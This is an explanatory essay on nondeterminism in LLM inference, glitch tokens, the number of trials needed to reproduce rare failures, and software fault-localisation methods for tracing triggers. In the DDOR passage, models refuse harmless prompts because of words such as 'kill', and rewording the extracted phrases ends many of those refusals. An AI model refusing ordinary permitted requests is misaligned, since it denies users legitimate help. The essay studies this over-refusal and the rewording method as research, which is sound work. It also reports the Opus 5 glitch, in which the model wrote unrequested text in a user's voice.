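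Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) that the unpredictable finishing times of a GPU's parallel threads are not the main reason the order changes. Thread timing is a common explanation, and the article quotes a description of it from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025). But the kernels that run a language model normally add in a fixed order, so multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time.

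The order of addition depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. With a large batch, a kernel can compute each sum on a single GPU core. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and combine the partial results. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a user can't see or control. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about a widely used serving program, also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem.

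A private machine that handles one request at a time should give the same answer every time if the batch is the cause, but its answers would still vary if threads were the cause.

These rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs of the same model reached the same point in an answer. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word in each run, and the model then continued from two different texts. The gap between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it shrank from about 0.125 to almost nothing. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format used in both runs, adjacent numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step could have caused the swap.

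### How often it happens

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000-token answers came in 80 distinct versions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, these kernels took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

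The experiment used only one question, but the control is convincing because only the kernels changed. Yuan and colleagues had already found large effects across a wider range of conditions. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes out long working before its answer. In bfloat16, its accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,190 tokens. Both figures fell to zero with 32-bit numbers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gives shorter answers, the bfloat16 figures were only 1.71 points and 211 tokens.

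Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each text through Qwen2.5-0.5B twice alone, the second time as a control, and then in a batch of 32. Batching changed the top-scoring token at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), while the control run changed none. All 62 changes were among the 1,405 positions where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. These runs used float16. Another test of the same size produced 45 changes in float16, 320 in bfloat16, which is less precise, and none with 32-bit numbers.

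At a rate of 0.19% per token, the changes would affect about 4% of 20-token answers and 85% of 1,000-token answers if they were independent. The answer to a request to repeat one string should therefore be much easier to reproduce than a strange remark halfway through an essay.

The effect of batch size can also depend on the length of the text. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that with texts of 512 tokens, none of the batch sizes they tried changed the gap between the top two scores. With 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed it at more than half of the positions, while a batch of 32 never did. Anyone who tested only one length could wrongly conclude that a system always gives the same answer.

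### What this means for a bad embedding

Batch effects are too small to make a badly under-trained token pass Land and Bartolo's test. As calculated earlier, a token with a probability below 1% and one serious competitor scores at least 4.6 lower than that competitor. In the bfloat16 test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 99.9% of the changes in the gap were no larger than 0.375. Larger models may behave somewhat differently, but a token that fails by a wide margin should fail in every batch and on every machine.

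The wrong answer may still vary. For example, the model consistently failed to repeat " guiActiveUn", but its answer alternated between "You are not a robot." and "You are a banana." Whether this failure is reproducible therefore depends on what counts as the failure. It occurs every time if any failed repetition counts, but only about half the time if the answer must be "You are a banana."

Results are less predictable for tokens close to the pass mark. If the right output token and a wrong one have almost equal scores, the batch can affect whether the tested token counts as a glitch token. Strict tests such as GlitchQuiz probably include some of these borderline cases, so their lists of glitch tokens may change slightly between runs.

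Most chat products also use sampling, which adds much more variation than rounding does. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 5%, users will see it in about one conversation in twenty, even if the hardware never rounds differently. A deterministic set-up removes this variation, but it can return the same answer a thousand times without revealing that another answer was almost as likely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference in general.

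### How many trials are enough

If a failure has probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, we need

*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 5%, this gives 58.4, so 59 runs are needed. A failure that occurs in 70% of runs is much easier to find, but three runs still miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3³).

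| True failure rate | Chance that 3 runs miss it | Chance that 30 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.7% | almost zero | 3 |
| 20% | 51% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 5% | 86% | 21% | 59 |
| 0.8% | 98% | 79% | 373 |

The last row matches the 8 answers in 1,000 that gave Feynman's birthplace as "New York City". Most people who tried 30 times to reproduce a failure that rare would conclude that it didn't exist.

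By the same formula, after *n* runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n* for large *n*. Thirty normal answers rule out rates above about 10%, while three rule out only rates above 63%.

All of this assumes independent runs under the same conditions. If a service sends all of one user's requests to the same server, that user will learn little about the other servers from 30 attempts. At temperature zero on an idle private machine, 30 attempts are effectively one, because each will give the same answer.

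### The Claude Opus 5 reports of July 2026

On 27 July 2026, users of the social network X began sharing messages that made Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 5, behave strangely. The best-known trigger is a few ordinary words and a dash, which suggest that more text will follow. Claude often wrote the missing text itself, such as a story, a proof or a message in the voice of a user. The LessWrong post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* suggests that Claude was acting like a base model, which is trained to continue text but not to be an assistant.

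Readers of the post got very different results. One saw nothing unusual until someone pointed out that the message contained the wrong kind of dash. After this reader changed the dash and stopped using an option for quick answers, the strange behaviour appeared about 70% of the time. A second person confirmed that changing the dash made the difference. Another reader failed to reproduce the behaviour in more than 30 attempts on Claude's website, with the memory feature off and also in incognito mode, but then succeeded through the API, which programmers use to send requests directly to the model.

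Chance cannot explain the difference between these readers' results. At a reproduction rate of 70%, the probability of 30 failed attempts in a row is about 2 in 10 quadrillion. Some condition must have differed, and there are several candidates in the reports.

The system prompt is the best-tested of these. *I sent Claude Opus 5 …* (2026), a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, tested a related trigger made only of punctuation, with 649 calls through Amazon's Bedrock service and 720 through Anthropic's API. Claude ran the tests, another company's model checked the statistics, and the blogger published the raw responses. The same message sent ten times produced answers of 17 to 4,867 tokens. Through Anthropic's API with no system prompt, the model wrote an unrequested document in 7 to 10 of 12 runs. With a one-line system prompt telling it that it was chatting with a user through a messaging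 interface, it did so in 0 of 24 runs.

Claude's website adds a system prompt, which could explain why the trigger worked for one reader only through the API. But other people succeeded on the website, so the system prompt can't be the whole explanation. Nicholls reports in *What Claude saw below* that the trigger at first worked easily in the website's temporary chats. Many people failed with memory switched on, though Nicholls succeeded with it on. One LessWrong reader compared accounts on the same subscription tier and suspected that Anthropic was sending some accounts to a version without the problem.

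The reasoning setting also mattered, but only in combination with the system prompt. Austin's Nerdy Things found that the model still wrote documents in 10 of 12 runs with only reasoning turned on and in 9 of 12 with only a minimal system prompt, but in just 1 of 12 with both. Someone who changed one setting at a time would have concluded that neither made a difference.

An earlier result in the same study shows how small samples can mislead. On Bedrock, the highest reasoning setting seemed to cure the problem because all four runs gave normal answers, but that is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 53%. Later runs through Anthropic's API show that reasoning alone is not a reliable cure, though they don't directly refute the Bedrock result because they used a different reasoning setting.

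Nicholls's first attempt alone would have been misleading, because Claude replied sensibly that nothing had arrived. When Nicholls pressed "retry" with the same message, Claude produced a short biography of Nicholls's late father.

One LessWrong reader reported that the trigger had worked on the website but that Anthropic seemed to have patched it. Nicholls could no longer trigger the behaviour reliably in Opus 5 after 2 August, although the trigger still worked better in the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic had not commented publicly, so people have only inferred the fix from failed attempts. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, notes that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. If so, any fix to Opus 5 was probably in the surrounding software or the system prompt, and the fault may still be in the weights.

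### Which account fits Opus 5

The failure occurred through both Amazon's service and Anthropic's own, which use different serving software, so a bug in either one is a less likely cause. Some users feared a different serving fault, in which Claude was showing them other people's messages. Nicholls considers this extremely unlikely, because the supposed messages contained phrases Claude often uses and details from Nicholls's life that Claude's memory feature had saved.

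An under-trained token is also an unlikely cause, since the trigger contains only common words and a dash. More plausibly, post-training had not taught the model clearly enough where a user's message ends and its own answer begins. The effect of the system prompt is consistent with this, because a description of a conversation could make the model more likely to treat a nearly empty message as a mistake.

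Tang and colleagues cite Opus 5 as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models. They define a glitch token as an anomalous vocabulary entry, but nobody has identified one in the Opus 5 trigger. Including Opus 5 broadens the category to cover almost any short message with a surprising effect.

### What a report needs to record

The Opus 5 reports show why a description such as "I tried it and it worked" is of little use to anyone else. A report that others can check should record at least seven conditions:

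- **Model version.** Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 responded differently after 2 August, so "Claude" is not specific enough.
- **Token IDs.** Two dashes can look almost the same and still enter the model as different tokens. Websites also change them. One edition of Nicholls's essay contains a pair of hyphens where the same sentence in *What Claude Saw Below*, the LessWrong edition, has a single long dash. If the tokenizer is secret, the exact bytes of the message are the best substitute.
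- **System prompt.** A single line reduced the rate from more than half to zero in 24 runs.
- **Sampling settings.** Temperature and top-p determine how often an unlikely token appears.
- **Reasoning setting.** "Default" is not enough, because defaults change. Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium on 4 March 2026 and reversed the change on 7 April.
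- **Route.** The website, the API and outside platforms may add different text or use different servers.
- **Date and time.** The August 2025 fault in Claude Opus 4.1, described earlier, lasted 56.5 hours according to a notice that Willison quotes, so tests a day before or after could have missed it.

The report should also give the number of runs, the number of failures and the rule for deciding which runs failed. In the API tests by Austin's Nerdy Things, 10.7% of calls ended in a refusal, sometimes after the model had written text that the API then withheld. Counting those calls as normal answers would have made the failure look rarer than it was.

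### The Russian word that was said to break ChatGPT

A report from October 2026 lacks most of this information. A user on X wrote that she was at a doctor's appointment and asked ChatGPT to translate a sentence into Serbian. The sentence contained "полупозвонок", a medical term for a malformed vertebra. She said ChatGPT "hissed" at her for three screens instead of translating it.

The journalist German Vologzhanin tried a sentence with the same word on his own phone and got an ordinary translation. His article for androidinsider.ru, *Нашли слово, которое ломает ChatGPT на Android. Я проверил* (2026) ("Someone found a word that breaks ChatGPT on Android. I checked"), offers three possible reasons for the difference: ChatGPT's answers vary, different users may have different versions of the model, and OpenAI may already have fixed the problem. He found no comment from OpenAI and sensibly concludes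 that a single post doesn't prove the word breaks ChatGPT for everyone.

His own test shows almost as little, because a single attempt would most likely produce a normal answer at any failure rate below 50%. He advises readers to repeat the request a few times in new chats, but if the failure occurs in 5% of attempts, three attempts would miss it about 86% of the time.

A long and uncommon word is unlikely to have its own vocabulary entry, so the article's possible explanation, glitch tokens, may not apply. The tokenizer probably splits the word into more familiar pieces, such as "полу" ("half"). Looking up the token IDs would show whether any piece is a rare token. If none is, the next step would be to give the model the user's exact sentence many times, because the rest of the sentence may have mattered more than the word.

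### Flaky tests in software

Software engineers have a similar problem with flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. Common causes are timing, test order, data left over from an earlier test, and outside services that respond unpredictably. In the Opus 5 reports, saved memories closely resemble leftover data, and account routing resembles an outside service that the tester can't control.

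The quickest response to a flaky test is to run it again and accept a pass. This avoids delays, but it can hide a real but occasional bug. More careful teams quarantine the test, so that it keeps running and its failures are recorded, but it can't block a release. Then, to make the failure predictable, they may run the test hundreds of times under heavy load, fix the random seed, start from a clean state, or replace an outside service with a simple stand-in, until they find a condition under which the test always or never fails.

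To try to reproduce the failure, testers can start a new conversation with memory off, use the API with a known system prompt, and set the temperature to zero. With an open model, they can also fix the batch size or use batch-invariant kernels. If the failure then occurs every time on several machines, a serving fault is unlikely. If it disappears when only the batch size changes, two tokens probably had nearly equal scores, and the next step is to find out why the strange one scored so highly.

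An ordinary program should normally give the same result each time, so even one unexplained failure is a sign that something is wrong. A model that samples its answers is supposed to vary, and five strange answers in 100 may reflect the probabilities it learned. Engineers must therefore decide what failure rate they will accept and run enough trials to measure the actual rate. They would need about 430 runs of each of two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level.

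## Narrowing down the trigger with software fault localisation

A failure rate measures how often a failure occurs, but not which parts of the input are needed to trigger it. The user who said that "полупозвонок" broke ChatGPT, for example, had sent a whole sentence. Programmers face the same problem when a long file crashes a program, and they have developed automatic methods to search for the relevant part. Delta debugging deletes pieces of one failing input. Spectrum-based localisation compares many failing and passing runs. Differential testing and bisection compare versions or settings of the system itself.

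All of these methods are used to find the trigger, not the fault. If one of them reduces a long prompt to a single token, a bad embedding becomes a likely explanation, but the shorter prompt doesn't show what is wrong with the embedding.

### Delta debugging

In July 1999, the bug database of the Mozilla web browser held more than 370 reports that nobody had simplified. In *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) showed how to simplify such reports automatically. In one case, printing an 896-line web page crashed the browser. Their algorithm, ddmin, cut the page to one line in 57 tests. A second pass, character by character, left only the tag that creates a drop-down menu.

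The algorithm divides the current input into *n* parts of about equal size, starting with *n* = 2, and follows these steps:

1. Test each part alone. If the failure occurs, keep only that part, set *n* back to 2 and start again.
2. If no part fails alone, test the input with each part removed in turn. If the failure occurs, keep the shorter input, lower *n* by 1 (but not below 2) and start again.
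3. If that doesn't work either, double *n*, up to the number of elements left, and start again.
4. Stop when every part is a single element and no test in steps 1 and 2 produces the failure.

Suppose a prompt has eight tokens, and the model fails only when tokens 3 and 6 are both present. The table shows every test that ddmin runs, excluding repeats.

| Tokens left | *n* | Tokens tested | Result |
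|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 2 | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} | no failure |
| 1 to 8 | 4 | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8} | no failure |
| 1 to 8 | 4 | {3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8} | failure, so delete 1 and 2 |
| 3 to 8 | 3 | {3, 4, 7, 8} | no failure |
| 3 to 8 | 3 | {3, 4, 5, 6} | failure, so delete 7 and 8 |
| 3 to 6 | 4 | {3}, {4}, {5}, {6}, {4, 5, 6} | no failure |
| 3 to 6 | 4 | {3, 5, 6} | failure, so delete 4 |
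| 3, 5, 6 | 3 | {3, 6} | failure, so delete 5 |
| 3, 6 | 2 | nothing new | stop |

The search takes 16 tests and ends with {3, 6}. Testing each token alone would have found nothing.

The result is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear. It may not be the smallest trigger, because removing two elements together might still leave a failing input. For example, a model might fail on tokens 3 and 6 only if the quotation marks around them are both present or both absent. If ddmin reaches the four tokens made up of 3, 6 and the two marks, it stops there, even though the model would also fail on 3 and 6 alone. It stops because the model doesn't fail on either half or on any single token, and removing one token always separates 3 from 6 or leaves an unmatched mark. *AutoDiDact (2026)* tries to avoid this kind of problem by working out from the failing input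 which pieces belong together.

ddmin needs at most *N*² + 3*N* tests for an input of *N* elements, which is 88 for eight tokens and about a million for a thousand. If a single token is responsible, and every candidate that contains it fails, the limit falls to 2 log₂ *N*, or about 20 tests for a thousand tokens. Checking every subset of a thousand tokens to find the smallest trigger would be impossible.

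*Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization (2020)* is an early application of delta debugging to the inputs of a neural model. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used ddmin to shorten a prompt containing worked examples for six language models. They kept a deletion only if the model's answers still matched its original ones. On average, they could remove 65% of the prompt's 1,749 characters, ranging from 38% to 87% depending on the model and temperature.

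The shortened prompts worked only partly on other models. At temperature zero, 22 of 30 pairings of a shortened prompt with a different model gave usable output, and only 8 reproduced the original answers in full. One model's shortened prompt gave no usable output on any of the other five. A trigger that ddmin finds on one model may therefore be incomplete or irrelevant on another, so testers should repeat the reduction for each model they want to diagnose.

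### Keeping the same failure

Each deletion changes the prompt, so the failure at the end of the search may differ from the one at the start. Zeller and Hildebrandt saw this when they fed random characters to Unix programs. Counting any crash as a failure, they used ddmin to cut one 1,000-character input for a text formatter to 2 characters, but those 2 characters triggered a different crash. When they also required the program to crash in the same place as it had on the full input, 60 characters remained. *SEDCoT (2026)*, which uses delta debugging to help a language model translate COBOL programs, warns of the same risk when an oracle records only whether a test passed or failed.

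A model's output doesn't show where the calculation went wrong, so the oracle usually has only the text to go on. This makes repetition failures awkward to reduce. Suppose the oracle counts any answer that lacks " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a failure. Once ddmin deletes "repeat", the model is no longer being told to write the string, so the oracle will report a failure whatever else the prompt contains. ddmin could then delete the suspicious token itself.

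Testers can avoid this by protecting the request from deletion and reducing only the text around it. They can also require each reduced prompt to produce the original wrong answer, such as "distribute". But an oracle this strict will miss some failures when the answer varies, as it did for " guiActiveUn".

Refusals are easier to work with because they are a positive sign of failure, not just the absence of a correct answer. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a version of ddmin on harmless prompts that models refused. It deleted sentences first, then words once a single sentence was left, and used a small model to judge whether each answer was a refusal. The small model agreed with human reviewers on 394 of 400 answers. Finding the phrase that triggered a refusal took an average of about 11 queries for short prompts and 18 for longer ones. In "How do I kill a python process running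 in the background?", the word "kill" was enough to trigger a refusal. Replacing it with "terminate" led the model to answer.

That last step is important because a phrase that causes a refusal by itself may not have caused the original one. The method extracted "create misleading" from a question about writing a misleading email for a security training exercise. A model might refuse those two words because they leave out the harmless purpose given in the original question.

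Zhou and colleagues tested the extracted phrases by rewriting only those phrases in the original prompts. This ended the refusal for 86% of prompts in one collection, but only 52% in another. In the remaining cases, the new wording may still have been too sensitive, or something else in the prompt may also have caused the refusal. They warn against treating the trigger they find as the only root cause, because a prompt can contain several separate triggers.

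### Deleting tokens instead of characters

Deleting whole words suits refusals, which depend mainly on meaning. To test a suspected glitch token, ddmin should delete token IDs instead, because deleting characters forces the tokenizer to split the remaining text again, which may produce tokens that weren't in the original prompt.

The toy tokenizer described earlier splits "hotel" into h-otel. Deleting the "o" leaves "htel", which it splits into h-t-e-l. Deleting one character therefore replaces the token "otel" with three different tokens, so ddmin's result doesn't show whether the failure depended on the letter or on the token.

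Character deletion can also create a glitch token. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, deleting "Inf" from "Infrastructure" would probably leave the glitch token "rastructure", and the search might then end with a trigger the user never entered.

If a tester deletes token IDs and then converts the result back into text, the tokenizer may split that text differently. The toy tokenizer splits "hot-el" into h, ot, a hyphen, e and l. Removing the hyphen's ID leaves four tokens, but the text now reads "hotel", which the tokenizer splits into h and otel. With an open model, testers can avoid this by sending the IDs directly. If a service accepts only text but its tokenizer is public, they can encode each candidate again and check whether the IDs have changed. Zeller and Hildebrandt's method allows an "unresolved" result for tests in which they have, and ddmin doesn't accept a deletion based on such a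 result.

Testers who send token IDs directly may use a sequence that ordinary text can never produce, so they should confirm the final trigger with text that a user could enter.

Even a clean deletion shortens the prompt and shifts later tokens to earlier positions. Length can affect rounding, as the batch-size experiments showed, so an answer that depends on two nearly equal scores may change for this reason alone. Replacing tokens with a neutral filler keeps the length constant, but testers then need to try more than one filler in case the filler itself affects the answer.

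### Failures that occur only sometimes

One of delta debugging's assumptions, according to lecture notes from the University of Washington, is that failures are reproducible, but language models often violate it. In the eight-token example, suppose the model fails in 30% of runs when tokens 3 and 6 are both present and in 2% of runs otherwise. To follow the path in the table, ddmin needs 16 correct results. The four candidates that contain both tokens should count as failing, and the other 12 should not.

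| Rule for counting a candidate as failing | Correct when both tokens are present | Wrong when one or both are missing | Chance that all 16 results are right | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only run fails | 30% | 2% | 0.6% | 16 |
| At least 1 of 10 runs fails | 97% | 18% | 8% | 160 |
| At least 4 of 30 runs fail | 99% | 0.3% | 93% | 480 |

With a single run, ddmin usually misses the failure and keeps tokens it should delete. Accepting any failure in ten runs fixes this but creates a worse problem, because a chance failure can cause ddmin to delete token 3 or 6, and it never restores a deleted token. Thirty runs with a higher threshold make both mistakes unlikely.

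*Handling Flaky or Slow Failures*, a guide to program reduction, suggests accepting a candidate if at least two of three runs fail. This majority vote works well for a failure that occurs in most runs. But if a failure occurs in 30% of runs, at least two of three runs will fail only 22% of the time, so the vote detects it less often than a single run would.

Groce and Holmes, in *Practical Automatic Lightweight Nondeterminism and Flaky Test Detection and Debugging for Python*, found that ordinary reduction can make an intermittent failure much rarer. They compare this to publication bias. If researchers test many treatments and publish only the successes, some of those successes will be flukes. Similarly, ddmin tries many candidates and keeps those that happen to fail.

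Their remedy is to repeat the experiment. They run each candidate ten times and check whether it fails often enough. They accept a candidate only if it passes ten of these checks in a row, and reject it the first time it doesn't pass. Most bad candidates are rejected early, so this takes fewer runs than testing every candidate a hundred times.

Groce and Holmes tested this on a database library, with a sequence of 287 steps that behaved inconsistently about half the time. Ordinary reduction cut it to 16 steps, but these showed the behaviour in only 24% of runs. Running each candidate a hundred times took more than 33 minutes and gave an even less reliable result. The repeated checks took just over ten minutes and produced a 14-step sequence that showed the behaviour more often.

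Reducing a test can also make its failure more frequent. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) studied an elevator controller and a small robot in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*. Their basic method runs each candidate test 30 times by default, groups the failures by type, and checks statistically that the original type still occurs about as often as before. Many of the shortened tests failed more reliably than the originals, probably because the deleted parts had added irrelevant variation.

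Deleting part of a prompt can make a failure less common if that part belongs to the trigger, or more common if it was suppressing the failure. In the Opus 5 tests, for example, deleting the one-line system prompt would have brought the failure back. A report of a reduced prompt should therefore include that prompt's own failure rate, measured in new runs after the search ends. Alfageeh and colleagues checked each successful candidate a second time during the search and treated inconsistent ones as unresolved. Even so, only four of their six models gave the original answers in all ten runs of a later test at temperature zero.

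### Spectrum-based localisation

Delta debugging starts with one failing input and needs many new runs, whereas spectrum-based localisation can start with records of past runs. In software, spectrum-based localisation notes which lines of code each test ran and gives high scores to lines that ran mostly in failing tests. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair (2026)* names Tarantula and Ochiai among the representative formulas for these scores.

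Let *F* and *P* be the total numbers of failing and passing runs, and let *f* and *p* be the numbers of those runs that include a particular line. *Automated Repair of C Programs Using Large Language Models (2025)* gives the two formulas in this form:

Tarantula = (*f*/*F*) / (*f*/*F* + *p*/*P*)

Ochiai = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *p*))

Both scores run from 0 to 1. That paper gives them to a language model to help it repair faulty programs. Diagnosing the language model itself requires counting something different. A program runs some lines and skips others, but in a standard language model every input passes through every layer, so a list of the layers that ran would be the same for passing and failing runs. It is more useful to count factors that vary between runs, such as the prompt's tokens and length, the temperature or the server.

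Suppose testers have 20 failing and 80 passing runs.

| Factor | Failing runs | Passing runs | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect token | 18 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Long context | 20 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| A word that occurs in just one run | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| The system prompt used in every run | 20 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The Ochiai score is 18 / √(20 × 20) = 0.90 for the token and 20 / √(20 × 60) = 0.58 for long context. The token looks like the better explanation, so it is the factor to test first if there is time for only one. But two runs failed without it, so it isn't necessary for the failure. No run failed without long context, so long context may well be necessary. Its score is lower because many passing runs also had it, as we would expect of a condition that is necessary but not sufficient.

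The system prompt could also be necessary, but these data can't show whether it is, because every run included it. The evidence about " newcom" has the same gap, because every prompt in it contains an anomalous string.

The choice of formula matters for words that occur only once. Tarantula gives the highest possible score to anything that appears only in failing runs, even if it appears just once. Prompts written by different people contain many such words, so coincidental matches could fill the top of the list. Ochiai gives these words low scores because each appears in only one of the 20 failing runs.

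Ochiai can also be too strict, because it gives a low score to a trigger that usually doesn't cause the failure. For example, ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". OpenAI did not publish the overall rate of mentions, but if 0.1% of all responses contained one, Tarantula would score Nerdy at 0.96. Ochiai would score it at only 0.13, because most Nerdy responses didn't mention goblins. For an intermittent failure, it is safer to calculate both scores and ignore factors that appear in only a few runs.

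Neither formula considers combinations of factors. Eighteen of the failing runs contained the token, and all of them had long context. If neither of the two passing runs with the token had long context, then the token and long context together always produced the failure, and the combination scores 0.95 on Ochiai, higher than either factor alone. If both had long context, the combination scores 0.90, the same as the token alone. The single-factor counts are identical in both cases, so testers have to check the individual runs.

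Effects that depend on another setting are even easier to miss. In the Opus 5 tests with reasoning turned on, 10 of the 12 runs without a system prompt failed, compared with 1 of the 12 with one. Pooling the two groups gives 11 failures in 24, which makes reasoning look like a partial cure in general. Checking every pair of factors would reveal the difference, but a thousand factors form almost half a million pairs, and with only 100 runs some pairs would match the failures by chance.

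Factors also tend to occur together in ordinary use. For example, people who paste code into a chatbot often send long messages with unusual punctuation, so a fault triggered by punctuation would also give code and length high scores. With language models, investigators can easily solve this problem by creating new runs at random.

For the eight-token prompt, testers could keep or delete each token with equal probability. In 100 such runs, about 25 would contain both tokens 3 and 6 and fail. Tokens 3 and 6 would then each score about 0.71 on Ochiai, compared with 0.35 for each of the others, but only the counts for the pair would show that both must be present. Unlike ddmin, this approach doesn't depend heavily on any single result, so it suits intermittent failures.

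### Differential testing

Some triggers are not in the prompt. Differential testing runs the same input on two systems and compares their behaviour. As Groce and Holmes explain, if two programs should behave identically but don't, at least one of them is wrong. Language models are not supposed to behave identically, so a difference between two models' answers proves little by itself. The comparison becomes useful when the two systems differ in only one known way and testers measure the same failure in both.

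For anyone who has the weights, the hardware comparison described earlier is the simplest of these tests. Testers should compare the scores as well as the text, because rounding changes the scores only slightly, while a serving fault can change them greatly. They should also compare repeated runs on each system, since a difference between systems means little unless it is larger than the variation within each one.

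The tokenizer is much harder to change. Each of a model's embeddings is tied to a token ID, so a different tokenizer would select the wrong embeddings and the model would produce nonsense. But testers can keep the tokenizer and split the same text into other tokens from its vocabulary, as Jang and colleagues did with their pairs of incomplete tokens. To test the tokenizer itself, researchers have to train a separate model for each tokenizer, as Chizhov and colleagues did with small code models.

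Comparing model versions is easy but rarely isolates the cause of a failure. A change of tokenizer may explain why the Claude 3 models copied strings that Claude 2.1 could not, but new models usually also differ in training data, size and post-training. The comparison is still useful for showing that a failure is specific to one model.

Settings such as temperature, reasoning and the system prompt can interact, so changing them one at a time may miss the combination that triggers the failure. Four settings with two options each have only 16 combinations, so testing them all is often practical. For longer lists, ddmin can search the settings the same way it searches an input. Zeller and Hildebrandt did this with a C compiler that crashed when they turned on optimisation. Turning on 31 further options together prevented the crash, and ddmin needed seven tests to find one option that did so.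 When they removed that option from the list and searched again, ddmin found a second in another seven tests. Therefore, when one setting stops a failure, other settings may stop it too, and the one found may only work around the fault.

When a similar input passes, Zeller and Hildebrandt recommend a more general algorithm called dd, which shortens the failing input and lengthens the passing one until the difference between them is minimal. This is usually faster than reducing the failing input with ddmin. In the Mozilla case, dd needed seven tests to find one character that made the difference between a crash and normal printing, while ddmin needed 26 to reduce the same line fully. The Opus 5 trigger would have suited this approach, because the reader who saw no strange behaviour at first had a message that differed only in the type of dash.

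### Searching a version history by bisection

When a failure appears after a long series of changes, bisection finds the change responsible by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. Suppose a company has made 16 software deployments since the last version known to be good, and the latest version fails. Engineers test version 8 and find that it works, so the failure was introduced later. Version 12 fails, version 10 fails and version 9 works, so version 10 is the first bad one. Four tests are enough for 16 versions, and ten for about a thousand.

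The method assumes that engineers can run every version and that the behaviour changed from good to bad only once. It also needs a reliable result at each step, because one mistake sends the search into the wrong half. If each result is right 95% of the time, all the results in a ten-step search are right only about 60% of the time.

Serving software often meets these conditions. The weights stay the same while engineers deploy one change after another, and the company can usually go back to an earlier version. A sharp increase in failures on a particular day, like ChatGPT's nonsense in February 2024, is a good candidate for bisection. Engineers may not need it, though, if there was only one deployment that day.

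However, bisection finds the change that made a failure appear, which may not be the change that introduced the fault. Anthropic's compiler bug existed before August 2025, but a workaround had been hiding it. A search for the first version that dropped the most probable tokens would probably have ended at the deployment that removed the workaround. Engineers who stopped there might have restored the workaround and left the compiler bug in place. Anthropic's three overlapping bugs would also have made a search unreliable if it used a general oracle such as "the answer is worse", because the oracle could have detected one bug at some steps and a different one at others.

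Bisection is much less useful for a newly trained model, because there is no intermediate version between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 that contains half of the differences. Engineers can list the changes in data, rewards and training method, but testing any subset of them would require another training run. Even repeating the same training with a different random order could change which borderline tokens fail. The changes may also interact.

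Developers usually save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different stages of training, and engineers can search these to find when a behaviour appeared. For example, if a model starts to write a stray character only after supervised fine-tuning, its earlier training is a less likely source. Engineers can then look at the data used between the last good checkpoint and the first bad one. But a habit may grow gradually, as the use of "goblin" did across several versions. The first bad checkpoint then depends on how frequent the habit must be before engineers count it as a failure.

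Outsiders can rarely use bisection on a hosted model. They can't run last month's serving software, and the company may have changed the system prompt without notice. Sending the same set of test prompts every day would at least give them dated results to compare, but they would have to start before the failure appears.

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
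| Delta debugging | Many new runs of one prompt, and ideally its token IDs | The same failure remains recognisable and repeatable as the prompt gets shorter | Finding the trigger of a different failure |
| Spectrum-based localisation | Records of many passing and failing runs | Factors vary independently of one another | Blaming something that merely accompanies the trigger, or missing a combination |
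| Differential testing | Two systems that differ in one known respect | Everything else stays the same | Attributing the effect of a hidden difference to the part that changed |
| Bisection | Every version in an ordered history | The behaviour changed from good to bad only once | Blaming the change that exposed an older fault |

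## What interventions and repairs show about the cause

Fault localisation can narrow a failure to one token, but it can't show what goes wrong when the model processes that token. Researchers who have the weights can also change part of the model. If the failure then disappears, the part they changed may have been at fault, but the repair alone doesn't prove it.

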